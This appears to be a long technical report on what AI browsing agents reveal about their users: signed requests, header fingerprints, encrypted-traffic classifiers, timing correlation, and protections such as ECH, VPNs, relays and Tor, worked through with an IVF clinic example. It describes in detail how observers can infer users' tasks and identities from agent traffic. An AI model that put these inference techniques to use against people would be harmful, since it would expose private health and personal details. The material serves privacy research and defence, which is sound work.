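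ChatGPT's agent signs its requests, and so does the browser Amazon rents to developers through its Bedrock AgentCore service. Google signs some of its agent's requests and calls this experimental. Rijo (2026) reported in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* that Meta started signing a few requests from its agent Muse around 12 October. An IETF working group adopted the draft standard for these signatures on 1 September 2026, more than a year after companies began using it. Of the agents Wang and colleagues tested, Atlas, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern did not sign their requests.

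The signature identifies the product, not the user. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* makes the same distinction when it defines a signed agent as one that takes instructions from an end user while the infrastructure it runs on signs its requests.

How much the signature reveals about a user depends on how the operator hands out keys. Amazon plans to introduce keys for individual customers, which would let a site tell apart the businesses that rent Amazon's browser. If an operator gave every user a separate key, the signature would work like a cookie that the user couldn't delete, and every site would see the same one.

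Signing requests suits cloud-run agents much better than local ones. If every copy of a local agent's browser extension shared one private key, anybody could extract it from their own computer and sign with it. A separate key on each computer would identify the user. A local agent also gains less from signing, since a signature would only show which of its user's visits were automated.

### What sites want to know

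Website owners have good reasons for wanting to recognise agents. More than half the traffic to sites Cloudflare serves is automated, according to Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026), and some of it is attempts to break into accounts or copy content. Slides on Google's reCAPTCHA, shown at an IETF meeting, described agents as "guilty by association" because anti-abuse systems look for automation. The slides also argued that sites want the customers agents bring. A site that can reliably identify an agent can let it in.

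Cloudflare argued in a position paper on 5 November that this isn't enough. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) summarises its complaint that a site dealing with a cloud-run agent sees the agent but not the person, yet bears the cost if that person disputes a purchase or abuses a password. Cloudflare wants sites to be able to "recognize, serve, and hold accountable" the user behind an agent as if the user had visited directly. It has announced a coalition to develop open standards that an agent could use to prove who it works for.

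Cloudflare's customers can already act against a single user of a shared agent by using a Hashed User ID. When somebody logs in, Cloudflare turns the username into a scrambled identifier that, according to Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection*, is specific to one site. A clinic can therefore block an abusive account without blocking everybody else who uses the same agent. The clinic and a pharmacy shouldn't be able to match their users by comparing identifiers. The site doesn't learn a new identity, because the user has already logged in.

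Standards that go further and identify the user could remove the main privacy advantage of cloud-run agents. People comparing IVF prices have no account with most of the clinics, and today each clinic sees only another visit from a widely used product. If agents routinely attached a user identifier, even one that differed between sites, each clinic could recognise the same person on every visit. A site hardly needs to recognise visitors to show them a price list, though it may well need to before accepting a booking.

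Tom Loosemore of the consultancy Public Digital, in *Know Your Agent* (2026), advises public services to check an agent's credentials where it has any, and to limit the action itself, for example with a spending cap or a fresh confirmation from the customer. These limits work even when an agent in the user's own browser looks exactly like the user, and they don't require the service to fingerprint anyone.

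A signature can also reduce the need for fingerprinting. *FP-Agent* measured 418 browser features to identify products, and on a local machine many of those features describe the owner's computer. A signature identifies the product without them. But signing is voluntary and criminals won't do it, so sites will probably keep fingerprinting clients that don't sign. Google advises sites to treat signatures as a supplement to checking addresses.

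Signing may also favour large companies. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that Cloudflare decides which signatures make access easier, through a programme that requires operators to apply, meet its policy and send enough traffic. A small agent designed for privacy could have too little traffic to qualify and be blocked more often than ChatGPT. Its users would then have a reason to move to a large provider, which sees all their tasks.

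### Removing headers

Removing a header to protect users can make them easier to identify, because its absence is also a trait. A developer might delete Accept-Language, shorten the User-Agent header or block the scripts that read fonts and screen size. Suppose that 40,000 people visit the Leeds clinic's site in a month, 80% of them send British English as their first language, and one in 2,000 sends no language. Sending British English reveals only 0.3 bits, because 32,000 visitors do the same, while deleting the header reveals 11 bits, because only 20 visitors send no language.

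Jarad and Bıçakcı consider a missing Accept-Language header a strong sign of automation, because browsers normally send one. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, the agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI never sent it, and AutoGen sent it in only 3% of requests. The omission does little harm to the user of a cloud-run agent, since every customer's requests lack the header. But a local agent that omits it on a home connection makes its user easier to single out, because few other people in the same area send requests without it.

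Replacing a header with a false one causes a different problem, because other layers may contradict it. If a request claims to come from Safari on an iPhone but has Chrome's handshake, the site can be fairly sure that one of the two is false. The 2026 studies found many such contradictions in agents as their makers ship them:

- AutoGen's User-Agent header usually named Microsoft's Edge browser, while its client hints named headless Chrome. The two disagreed in 93% of requests.
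- Crawl4AI put an old browser version in its User-Agent header, but scripts could still read the real one.
- Skyvern reported the New York time zone on a computer set to Los Angeles time. A site could compare that with the location of the IP address.
- ChatGPT's agent sometimes claimed to run on a Mac but pasted text with the Windows shortcut, Ctrl+V.

Kang and colleagues also report that 89% of Browser Use's requests had impossible combinations of Sec-Fetch headers. That figure may be too high because they counted a page visit as a violation if it lacked the header that marks a user's click, and real browsers omit that header when a script opens the page.

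Inconsistent browser properties can get an agent blocked. Fayolle and colleagues tested agents on sites with common bot defences, with and without the "stealth" modes that some products advertise. In normal mode, Crawl4AI passed reCAPTCHA and Turnstile, Cloudflare's equivalent. In stealth mode it failed both, although it got past a Cloudflare bot filter that had blocked it in normal mode. Stealth mode changes several browser properties, and Fayolle and colleagues believe the resulting inconsistencies made the agent more suspicious. Browser Use's stealth mode also did worse than its normal cloud mode, but mainly because the stealth mode's requests came from data-centre addresses with a bad reputation.

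Sites can also block an agent that sends truthful headers. ChatGPT's agent never got through Turnstile, probably because of something in its ordinary headers. A user who strips headers from a local agent will probably get more puzzles and refusals, and some may persist when the user browses in person from the same IP address.

### Making users look alike

The alternative is to give many users the same complete fingerprint, so that each is hard to tell from the rest. Cloud-run agents already come close to this. In the clinic example, if 400 of the 40,000 visitors come through one cloud-run agent and all have the same headers, handshake, screen and fonts, the fingerprint can't distinguish them from one another.

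Making agents' browsers look alike works only if every trait matches. A shared User-Agent header achieves little if the fonts still differ. The browsers also have to change at the same time, since a user who updates a month late stands out. A cloud provider can update all its machines together, but a local agent runs on whatever computer and browser its user has. Local software can still override some traits. Skyvern, for example, reported the same New York time zone and 1920 × 1080 screen on a Mac and on a Linux computer. But it didn't change the fonts or operating system that websites see, so its users would still differ from one another, and few other visitors share its odd combination of traits.

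Uniformity is less convenient for users who differ from the standard. If every cloud browser reports UTC and American English, a clinic's booking page may show appointments an hour off in summer, and someone who reads Polish will get English pages. The provider could offer a separate standard machine for each language, but each user would then blend in with fewer others. Also, if one customer of a cloud-run agent attacks a site and the site blocks the fingerprint, it blocks everyone else who shares it.

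It is usually best for a local agent to send the same headers as a common browser, in the same order and with the same values. Accept-Language is the one header worth changing. A user who lists British English, Polish and Welsh can cut the list to British English, which hides the unusual combination and puts the user with most other visitors to a Leeds clinic. Deleting the header would also hide the languages, but it would put the user in the group of 20.

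## Timing and size of encrypted traffic

Even if every agent sent the same headers, a network observer could tell some of their visits apart, because the size and timing of encrypted traffic vary from page to page.

### How a classifier recognises an encrypted site

Computers send data in packets, which usually hold at most 1,500 bytes. Anyone watching an encrypted connection can record each packet's size, its direction and the time since the previous one. When an agent opens the Leeds clinic's price page, it sends a small packet and receives the page's text, followed by a style sheet and perhaps half a dozen photographs. The regulator's directory might arrive as one long table with no pictures. Each page produces its own pattern, which stays roughly the same from one visitor to the next.

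Website fingerprinting exploits these patterns. An attacker visits each site of interest many times, records the packets and trains a classifier on them. The attacker then gives the classifier the packets from a stranger's visit, and it picks the most likely site.

Network operators can usually read the sites' names, and Jeong and colleagues found that visit times added little information beyond the names. Fingerprinting therefore matters mainly when something hides the names. A VPN, for example, sends all of a user's traffic through one encrypted tunnel to the VPN company, so the access provider sees a single destination. The packets still cross the provider's network in the same order and at about the same size.

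Tor, a free anonymity network, passes traffic through three relays, most of them run by volunteers, and cuts it into cells of about 512 bytes. The guard, the relay the user connects to, receives the user's IP address but not the site's address, while the exit relay contacts the site without receiving the user's IP address. Because the cells are the same size, they hide the size of each packet, but someone monitoring traffic near the user can still count the cells and record their direction and timing.

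### Closed worlds and open worlds

Hintz described website fingerprinting in 2002, and by 2011 researchers had tried it on several privacy tools, including Tor. Early attacks used hand-picked features. Later attacks used neural networks that learned the patterns directly from the packets, and they became very accurate in laboratory tests.

Critics objected that many of these tests took place in a closed world, where the user visits only sites that the classifier was trained on. In an open world, the user may visit any site and the attacker has to pick out the few monitored ones, which brings back the problem of false alarms. According to *Beyond a Single Perspective* (2025), accuracy also drops when the attacker monitors more sites, when users open several tabs at once, or when sites change after training.

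Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026) answered part of this objection in *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*. They ran a guard relay and recorded the cells of real Tor users, but not their IP addresses or destinations. They added automated visits to a set of monitored pages. When one visit in 11 was to a monitored page, the best classifier found 92.2% of those visits, and 95.6% of its alarms were correct.

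Those figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 0.4%. If only one visit in 1,000 were to a monitored page, fewer than one in five alarms would be correct. The attack therefore works best for an observer who already suspects someone or who monitors popular sites.

In an earlier test on real Tor traffic, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) found the attack effective only for small sets of sites. Shadbeh and colleagues think that test put the attacker at a disadvantage, because the attacker learned the patterns at an exit relay. An exit relay sees only a site's domain, so the attacker had to treat all of a site's pages as one. But Shadbeh and colleagues' own monitored visits were clean, automated page loads, which are easier to recognise than a person's browsing with a video playing in another tab.

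An attacker may find it easier to identify the pages an agent visits than those a person visits. An agent's visits are automated, like the page loads used to train the attack, and every customer of a cloud-run agent may have the same browser version. But an agent that opens ten pages at once would be harder to follow.

### Two links and their observers

An agent's traffic can cross two different links, and an observer's position determines what is left to infer.

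| Link | Who can watch it | What they know already | What they would have to infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local agent to websites | The user's access provider, employer or Wi-Fi operator; a Tor guard | The user's connection | The site, if something hides its name; what the agent does there |
| Cloud-run agent to websites | The agent provider's data centre and network suppliers | Which company runs the agent | The user |
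| User to cloud-run agent | The user's access provider, employer or Wi-Fi operator | The user's connection and the agent provider's name | The kind of agent and the task |

### Fifteen personas on ten websites

*PersonaFingerprint*, published in May 2026, examines whether the packets sent between an agent and websites reveal who is browsing as well as which site they are on. The researchers wrote 15 personas, such as a "Price-Sensitive Online Shopper" and a "Cautious Older Non-Expert User", and gave each one to a language model as a prompt. At every step, the model received a screenshot and a summary of its actions so far, then chose the next action, such as scrolling through reviews. A second agent carried out the action in a real browser. The experiment covered ten sites, including Amazon, YouTube, Reddit and LinkedIn.

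The researchers cut the recorded traffic into windows of 1,000 packets and kept only the packets' sizes, directions and the gaps between them. They trained a classifier on windows from some sessions and tested it on windows from others. It identified the site about 93% of the time. With the traffic from all ten sites pooled, it identified the persona about 84% of the time, compared with 6% for random guessing among 16 answers (the 15 personas and "none of these"). Elsewhere, the paper reports a persona figure of about 80%.

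The classifier learned to tell apart 15 prompts that the researchers had written to be different, all followed by the same system. Each prompt described a person's background and goals, but also how fast to browse, how far to scroll and how long to stay on a page. These results therefore don't show that an observer can recognise people, and the paper leaves tests on real users to future work.

The experiment is better evidence about agents, because real users give their agents standing instructions. If a user tells an agent to always compare prices and read the worst reviews first, its traffic may show a recognizable pattern on every shopping site it visits. A VPN would not remove this pattern, because it hides the sites' names but not the timing of the visits.

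It's also unclear how much of the signal was rhythm. A window of 1,000 packets usually holds at most about 1.5 megabytes, which can be less than one shopping page with its pictures, so the classifier may partly have recognised the kinds of pages a persona kept opening.

Even a correct persona would not identify anyone. If wrong guesses were spread evenly, 84% accuracy among 16 equally common answers would yield about 2.7 bits of information, enough to narrow 10,000 users to about 1,500. The classifier also assigned about a third of the windows from unfamiliar personas to one of the 15 it knew, so it would mislabel many real users.

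### Recognising a cloud-run agent from the user's side

An internet provider that sees a customer connect to ChatGPT doesn't normally know what the customer is doing there. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tried to find out with an attack called AgentPrint, described in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*. They studied GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT built for particular jobs, such as searching scientific papers or drawing diagrams. The part of the web address that names the GPT is encrypted, so the provider can't read it directly.

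Different activities produce visibly different traffic. A plain conversation produces a fairly even flow. A web search produces one burst while the GPT retrieves pages and another while it writes its summary. An image request produces a little text, a pause and then a large burst.

Zhang and colleagues recorded traffic from 50 GPTs, counted the packets and bytes in each slice of time, and trained a classifier on the counts. The classifier identified the GPT with an F1 score of 0.866 and distinguished five kinds of activity with a score of 0.924. When the researchers added GPTs that were not in the training data, the median score for the original 50 stayed above 0.80.

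The researchers designed their prompts to trigger each GPT's special function. Someone who asks a medical GPT about the weather would not produce its usual traffic pattern. The paper also counts 755,297 GPTs in October 2024, far more than an observer could study, although an observer may care about only a few.

AgentPrint is then used to infer user attributes, such as occupation, from the GPTs that a user chooses over time. In the occupation test, the attack was allowed three guesses among 12 broad groups. The guesses included the right group for 73.9% of simulated users in jobs where language models are especially useful, and for 58.9% of simulated users across all jobs. Blind guessing would succeed 25% of the time if the groups were equally common.

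The simulated users and the scheme for linking GPTs to jobs both came from O*NET, an American database of occupations, which probably helped the attack. The researchers also tested 49 real people and got 69.1%, but they started from the GPTs these people preferred to use, so the study never inferred a real person's job from their packets.

For the IVF user, the choice of agent most affects what an observer can learn. An observer who recognises a GPT made for fertility questions learns the subject at once, but recognising ChatGPT's general agent reveals much less. AgentPrint did not test whether the general agent's traffic would also reveal the task.

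### Traffic between an agent and its model

When a local agent uses a remote model, its exchanges with the model also cross the user's connection, where the internet provider can watch them alongside the agent's visits to websites.

In September 2026, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues published recordings of encrypted traffic from single conversations and teams of agents in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. The researchers ran open models on their own server, although the paper's full title mentions cloud services. For the single conversations, a classifier was used to identify which of six kinds of request a user had made, such as a summary, a piece of code or a logic puzzle. Using only the encrypted replies, it was right 67.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

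Each team had two to five agents working together on one of ten kinds of task, including bargaining, contract analysis and medical questions. The classifier identified the kind of task about 86% of the time. The abstract gives a figure of up to 90.7%, which doesn't match the detailed results. With the traffic of only one team member, the classifier was still right 66.5 to 78% of the time.

The attack would probably be less accurate in practice than these percentages suggest. The test was closed-world, every agent in the teams used the same small model, and the researchers recorded the team traffic inside one machine, without the delays of a real network. The ten kinds of task also came from different collections, so their prompts differed in length and layout. Because the amount of data that agents sent to the model was among the most useful clues, the classifier may partly have learned to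 recognise the collections. Accuracy fell to 52% when the researchers trained the classifier on teams in which all the agents talked to one another and tested it on teams with a central planner, or the reverse.

*ANT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a dataset released in October, is closer to ordinary use. It contains recordings of 3,114 runs of local agents on 20 tasks, with a log of what the agent was doing at each moment. Bursts of traffic appeared near the start of each step, when the agent called its model. The traffic also differed by kind of step. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, opened a web page, the recording included a DNS lookup and a download. When it searched the web, nearly all the traffic went to the model's provider, which carried out the search itself.

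Li and colleagues then tested 13 existing methods of traffic analysis, with the IP addresses removed, and found that the traffic still gave a rough indication of what an agent was doing. The methods sorted runs into five kinds of work with 43 to 73% accuracy, compared with about 33% for always giving the most common answer. They classified over a third of the runs that assessed scientific evidence as general question answering. For single steps, eight of the methods scored 36 to 46%, compared with 25% for always answering "search".

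The researchers retrained eight methods on parts of the traffic and found that the calls to the model carried most of the information about the kind of task. The methods did better with these calls alone than with all the traffic, by 5.6 percentage points on average. Hiding website names would therefore not hide the kind of task from an access provider that can pick out the model calls.

An agent's connections are harder to pick out in an office or a home than in ANT, where each run had its own virtual network. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) points out that an observer of such a network can see an encrypted connection but not the program that opened it, and that ordinary software can behave exactly like an agent.

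### Whisper Leak and padding

Chatbots send their answers a few words at a time, and the encrypted size of each piece depends on the length of the words in it. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether this reveals the subject of a conversation. For each of 28 models, they recorded the answers to 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and to 11,716 unrelated questions. Their classifiers scored above 97% for 17 of the models, where 100% means ranking every conversation about money laundering above every unrelated one. They projected that for many models an observer could find some of these conversations among 10,000 times as many others with no false alarms. However, 11,716 unrelated questions are too few to establish a false-alarm rate that low.

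Several providers responded by padding their answers with meaningless data to disguise the real size. According to Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), OpenAI added a field called "obfuscation", with random text of varying length, to each piece of a streamed answer. Microsoft did the same for the models on its Azure service, and Mistral added a similar field called "p". xAI also deployed a fix. Other providers declined or didn't reply.

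Padding lowered the classifier's score only from 97.5% to 92.9% on one model hosted by Azure. Even so, Microsoft considers the remaining risk impractical to exploit. McDonald and Bar Or also simulated two other defenses. Sending words in groups of five helped a lot with most models, and inserting fake packets helped moderately but doubled or tripled the traffic.

This kind of padding hides the sizes of messages but not their number or the pauses between them. Tor makes every cell the same size, yet Shadbeh and colleagues still recognised most of the monitored pages. In the team experiment by Pouryousef and colleagues, a classifier with no size information identified the task 54 to 59% of the time. Sending messages of equal size at a fixed rate would hide much more, but it wastes data and slows everything down.

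Agents could tolerate delay better than chatbots can. A user who has asked for a list of clinics expects to wait a few minutes and doesn't need every update along the way. A cloud-run agent could send nothing until it finishes and then send one padded result, so the user's internet provider would learn little more than how long the task took. Padding the agent's traffic with websites is harder, because page sizes differ from clinic to clinic.

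### Matching two sets of records by time

When an agent runs in the cloud, the clinic doesn't see the user's connection, and the user's internet provider doesn't see the connection to the clinic. Someone who obtained records from both the clinic and the provider might still be able to link the user to the clinic by comparing the times.

An agent sends its requests in bursts, with pauses while the model decides what to do next. If the product reports its progress to the user after each page, every visit also causes a small burst of traffic on the user's connection. A clinic's website might log requests at 14:03:41, 14:04:20 and 14:05:02, while an internet provider records bursts to one customer at 14:03:44, 14:04:23 and 14:05:05. The constant three-second delay suggests that the clinic's visitor is an agent working for that customer.

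This example uses invented numbers to estimate how strong the match would be. Suppose that 1,000 of the access provider's customers are using the same agent at that moment, and that each connection shows a burst every 40 seconds on average. An unrelated customer has about a 5% chance of a burst within a second of any given time, and so about a one in 8,000 chance of matching all three requests. The observer doesn't know the delay in advance and may have to try ten different ones, which raises the expected number of accidental matches among the 1,000 customers to about 1.25. A fourth request to the clinic would reduce that number to 0.06.

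Real customers would be harder to separate than this, because copies of the same agent tend to work at a similar pace. Kang and colleagues found that Claude sent its requests quickly and Gemini worked slowly, both with little variation. They also warn that an agent's pace may change with the task or the site.

Two websites could also compare their logs. If the fertility forum receives 500 visits a day from the same agent product, an average two-minute period contains 0.7 of them, so a visit to the forum just after one to the clinic is weak evidence that the two are linked. The evidence is much stronger if the agent goes back and forth between the sites, or if both visits concern Leeds. An analytics company with code on both sites would already have both logs.

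*RECTor* (Wu, Divakaran and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of matching on Tor. It assumes an observer who records some of the traffic entering the network at guards and some of it leaving at exits, either by running many relays or by controlling major network junctions. The method splits each recording into short periods and trains a neural network to give similar summaries to the two ends of the same connection. When much of the traffic was unrelated, it found up to 60% more of the true matches than earlier methods.

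A local agent that browses through Tor is exposed to this attack in the same way as a person. A cloud-run agent differs because it changes the data before passing it on. It may read a whole page and send its user one sentence about it, so the sizes on the two links won't match and the observer can compare only the times. There seems to be no published test of such matching on AI agents, either between two websites or between a website and a network operator.

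Matching also requires someone to have both records. Clinics and access providers ordinarily have no reason to exchange them, so the person most likely to try is an investigator who can order both to hand over their records.

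## Proxies and encrypted lookups

A proxy or an encrypted lookup changes which companies can see an agent's requests but doesn't reduce their number. In the IVF example, the access provider can learn only two of the four facts, health and place, from the site names, because TLS already hides the age and the budget. Hiding the agent's destinations can therefore keep at most those two facts from the access provider, and it usually reveals them to another company.

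### Encrypted lookups

Traditionally, a laptop sends the clinic's name to a DNS resolver in plain text. With DNS over TLS (DoT), which the IETF published in 2016, the laptop first opens an encrypted connection to the resolver and sends the name through it. DNS over HTTPS (DoH), published in 2018, puts the lookup inside an ordinary web request. DoT has its own port number, so a network operator can easily recognise and block it, while DoH looks much like other web traffic.

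The main browsers support DoH, but an agent that fetches pages with a simple script usually leaves lookups to the operating system, which may send them in plain text. Browsers can fall back to plain text too. In *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello*, Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues set Firefox to prefer DoH and loaded about 150,000 popular sites. On 21.5% of them, at least one request went out without DoH, probably because the encrypted lookup had failed.

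In the IVF example, encrypting lookups alone hides nothing from the access provider, because the laptop's next message, the ClientHello, still contains the clinic's name in plain text. If the browser sends its lookups to an outside company such as Cloudflare, that company now receives the name of every site along with the home IP address. Jeong and colleagues reconstructed prompts from this kind of list.

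### Encrypted Client Hello

Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) closes the gap that encrypted lookups leave. Rescorla and colleagues describe the steps:

1. The company that hosts the clinic's site publishes an encryption key in the DNS.
2. The laptop looks up the clinic and receives the key.
3. The laptop writes an inner ClientHello that names the clinic and an outer one that names only the hosting company. It encrypts the inner message and sends it inside the outer one.
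4. The host decrypts the inner message and connects the laptop to the clinic's site. If the key is out of date, the host replies with a new one and the laptop tries again.

Anyone who can read the lookup in step 2 learns the clinic's name, so ECH depends on DoH or something like it. Ullrich (2026) reported in *Encrypted Client Hello* that the IETF published ECH in the same week as a companion standard for delivering the keys through the DNS.

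For a site hosted by Cloudflare, the access provider sees only the outer name "cloudflare-ech.com", which more than a million sites may share. Hajda and colleagues found that much smaller groups of sites shared an outer name at other hosts. Some groups had only one site, which used its own name as the outer name.

Few sites offer ECH. Hajda and colleagues scanned 13.4 million domains in February 2025 and found it on 8.2% of them, and Cloudflare hosted 99.99% of those. In July 2025, 15.6% of the responding sites among the million most popular offered it. If each of the four sites in the IVF example had an independent 15.6% chance of offering it, ECH would hide all four names from the access provider in about one case in 1,700. Since any one of the names suggests fertility treatment, the provider could nearly always still infer it.

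More sites will probably adopt ECH, but Ristić (2026) warns in *ECH Is Done, But Can We Make It Work?* that upgrading servers and browsers will not be enough to make ECH effective. In the page loads, the first connection was private on 97.3% of the sites that offered ECH. On 8.9%, however, some request to the same domain exposed the name, often because the site's owner had protected the main address but not a subdomain such as "www". On 99.7%, the full page load exposed at least one name, usually that of an outside company whose code the page used.

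The particular combination of outside companies a page contacts might reveal that it belongs to a fertility clinic, even though the name of a map service alone doesn't. Hajda and colleagues leave that question open. An agent that fetches only a page's text avoids the requests to outside companies, but it may lack ECH. OpenSSL, the encryption library behind many simple scripts, did not support ECH in early 2026.

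Network operators can prevent the use of Encrypted Client Hello (ECH). Employers can turn it off on the computers they manage. Russia blocks connections that show the outer server name Cloudflare uses for ECH, while China and Iran appear to interfere with encrypted DNS lookups.

### VPNs and two-hop relays

A VPN hides every destination without needing support from the site. The laptop encrypts each packet and sends it to the VPN company's server, which removes that layer of encryption, replaces the laptop's IP address with its own and forwards the packet. Replies come back the same way. WireGuard, an open protocol that many VPN companies use, works like this.

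The IVF user's internet provider then sees one long connection to the VPN company and can no longer infer the health topic or the place from the traffic. The VPN company can now infer both, and it also has the user's home IP address and usually a payment account. The clinics no longer see the home IP address but still receive every page request, form entry and cookie.

A two-hop relay splits this information between two companies. The laptop wraps each request in two layers of encryption. The entry relay removes the outer layer, which reveals the exit relay's address but not the site the user wants. The exit relay removes the inner layer, which reveals the site's name, but the traffic arrives from the entry relay's address, not the user's. Linking the user to the clinic would require records from both companies.

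Apple's iCloud Private Relay, introduced in 2021, is the best-known example of a two-relay proxy. Apple runs the entry relay and other companies run the exits. The IETF has since standardised ways for ordinary web servers to relay traffic like this. Private Relay mainly covers Safari, so it does little to protect an agent that drives Chromium. A user might believe that the agent has the same protection as the rest of their browsing, even though its visits go straight out through the home connection.

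### Oblivious HTTP

Oblivious HTTP, which the IETF published in January 2024, separates the sender's address from a single request. Suppose a search provider offered it for step 6 of the IVF example, the query with the age and the budget:

1. The agent encrypts the query with a key from the search provider's gateway, the server that receives such requests.
2. It sends the encrypted query to a relay that a different company runs.
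3. The relay forwards the query to the gateway without the user's IP address.
4. The gateway decrypts the query and returns encrypted results by the same route.

The search provider still learns all four facts, but not the home address. The relay's operator learns that somebody at that address uses the search service, but nothing about IVF.

Oblivious HTTP requires the receiving service to run a gateway, so an agent can't use it to open an arbitrary clinic's site. It suits short, self-contained requests to a service that has agreed to take part. Google, for example, uses it when Chrome checks whether a web address is dangerous. Agents' searches would also fit well, but search services for programs normally require an account key with every query. The key would link a user's queries even with the IP address hidden. A provider could avoid this by letting many users share one key or by accepting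 anonymous payment.

### Tor

Tor, developed by the non-profit Tor Project, places a third relay between the entry and the exit so that those two don't connect directly. In the IVF example, the access provider sees only a connection to Tor.

Much of the protection people associate with Tor comes from Tor Browser, which is designed to give all its users nearly the same fingerprint and takes a different route through the network for each site. An agent that sends an ordinary Chromium browser's traffic through Tor hides its IP address but keeps its own fonts, screen size and cookies. If it uses one route for everything, the exit relay's operator can also see the regulator, the forum and both clinics in a single session.

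### A browser on the provider's servers

A cloud-run agent works like a VPN, but its operator also knows why the user is browsing because it has the user's account, the task and every page the agent loads.

Whether this is a good exchange depends mostly on where the model runs. If a local agent sends its context to a model on the provider's servers, the provider already has the task and the pages, so moving the browser there reveals little more. If the model runs on the user's own machine, a cloud browser reveals to the provider much of what the user had kept from it, at least every page and query.

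Cloud browsing also changes who can see the names of the sites an agent visits, but it doesn't hide them from everyone. Jeong and colleagues tested OpenAI's Deep Research, which browses from OpenAI's servers. From the names of the sites it visited, they reconstructed prompts with a function score of 0.680, compared with 0.770 for GPT Researcher, although they used only five prompts. The user's access provider could not have collected those names, but someone watching the traffic leaving OpenAI's servers could collect most of them, mixed with other customers' visits.

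The table applies each tool to the IVF example. In every row, the search provider still reads all four facts in the queries.

| Tool | Access provider | Who gains the site names | Search provider and clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoH or DoT alone | Keeps health and place | The resolver's operator, with the home address | No change |
| DoH with ECH | Loses only the names of sites that support ECH | The resolver's operator, with the home address | No change |
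| VPN | Loses health and place | The VPN company, with the home address | Lose the home address |
| Two-hop relay | Loses health and place | The exit relay, without the home address | Lose the home address |
| Oblivious HTTP for searches | Keeps health and place | Nobody | The search provider loses the home address |
| Tor | Loses health and place | The exit relay, without the home address | Lose the home address |
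| Cloud browser | Loses health and place | The agent provider, with the account | Lose the home address |

### Is this the only robust safeguard?

Jeong and colleagues conclude that full network-level protections, such as VPNs or anonymity systems, "remain the only robust safeguard", but they did not test any. The defenses they tested were decoy prompts and visits to fewer sites, and their attack assumes that the user has no encrypted DNS, ECH, VPN or Tor. The anonymity system they cite, ProxyGPT, is for sending anonymous questions to chatbots, which is a simpler problem than browsing. Their conclusion is therefore an argument from several premises, some of which hold better than others.

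A VPN, a relay or Tor hides all site names from the network operator. ECH hides only some, and the study's figures suggest that this achieves very little. The function score was 0.770 when the observer saw every site, 0.750 with 80% of them and 0.725 with 20%. It fell clearly only at 10%, to 0.610, so a protection against this attack has to hide about nine names in ten. If ECH hid 15.6% of an agent's sites, as the 2025 figure for popular sites would suggest, the attack would hardly be affected.

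The argument also assumes that no other company takes the network operator's place. Jeong and colleagues list VPN providers among the observers who could carry out the attack. A VPN moves the whole list of names, times and data volumes from the access provider to a company that can do the same things with it. This may still be worthwhile, since users can choose a VPN company more freely than an access provider, but they still have to trust the company they choose. Relays and Tor do better because no single party has both the names and the user's address.

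Hiding the names of sites may not hide which sites are visited, because packet sizes and timing can reveal a site through a tunnel. The classifier in *PersonaFingerprint* told ten sites apart, which is much easier than recognising the hundred sites of a research task among all those on the web. An observer who only wants to know whether somebody is visiting fertility clinics has fewer sites to recognise.

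Search providers and websites matter as observers, not just the network operator. The search provider reads the queries whatever route they take, and in the MosaicLeaks experiment an adversary who saw only the queries could infer company secrets. Websites see the agent's choices. The planted-link attack by Liang and colleagues did not require intercepting network traffic, so a VPN would not have changed what they received.

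The claim is reasonable if it concerns only the local network, which the study examined. There, a complete tunnel probably protects better than anything else that still lets the agent browse. The claim is wrong as general advice for someone who runs an agent, because removing a company's name from a query keeps the search provider from seeing it, and no proxy can do that.

### When a shared address hides somebody

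A VPN or relay address hides a user among the other people who share it, but details revealed over several visits can narrow that group if a site can link the visits. Suppose 5,000 customers use the same VPN address. A site that sees only the address has 5,000 candidates for each visit. One customer's agent visits the site on three different days. The first visit reveals the user's town, which one in 20 customers shares. The second reveals an age group that includes one in 10, and the third reveals an occupation shared by one in 25.

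Suppose 5,000 people share a proxy's address, and three visits made for one of them reveal facts that are true of 1 in 20, 1 in 10 and 1 in 25 people. If the site can't tell that the visits belong together, the first could be for any of 250 people, the second for any of 500 and the third for any of 200. If it can link them, and the facts are unrelated, only about 5,000 / (20 × 10 × 25) = 1 person fits all three, even though 5,000 people still share the address.

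A VPN changes the IP address but passes on the agent's cookies, headers and TLS handshake unchanged, so it does not prevent that linking by other means. A local agent with an unusual set of fonts, for example, remains recognisable from any address. A login or an account key at a search service links the visits with certainty, and even a signature that identifies only the agent product reduces the number of users a visit could have come from.

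Using a different IP address for each site makes it harder to link the visits within a single task, and using fresh cookies for each task makes it harder to link visits on different days. A user needs both, and a fingerprint that many other users share.

### Agents observed behind proxies

No published study seems to have measured what leaks when an agent runs behind a VPN, a relay or Tor. The nearest evidence comes from Fayolle and colleagues, who recorded where agents' visits came from and whether sites could recognise them, but did not try to infer anything about users.

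Requests from ChatGPT's agent always came from Cloudflare's network in the European Union. Browser Use's ordinary cloud version and Skyvern use residential proxies in the United States, which route requests through home internet connections. Browser Use's requests came from 35 different networks and Skyvern's from 34, and a reputation service classed only 1 to 2% of their addresses as data-centre addresses.

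Those changing addresses did little to disguise the software. About 98% of the connections from Browser Use's cloud version had the same handshake code, which no other product in the study had. This result is about identifying the software, but it shows that a site can still see whatever a proxy leaves unchanged.

### Delays, refusals and wrong locations

Every relay adds distance, which slows each round trip. Opening a page on a new site takes about three round trips, one to connect, one for the TLS handshake and one for the request. If a relay adds a hypothetical 50 milliseconds to each trip and Tor adds 300, an agent that opens 100 new sites one after another takes 15 seconds longer through the relay and 90 seconds longer through Tor. Pages that load material from many other domains take longer still. These delays probably matter less to an agent that works for several minutes than to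 a person waiting for each page.

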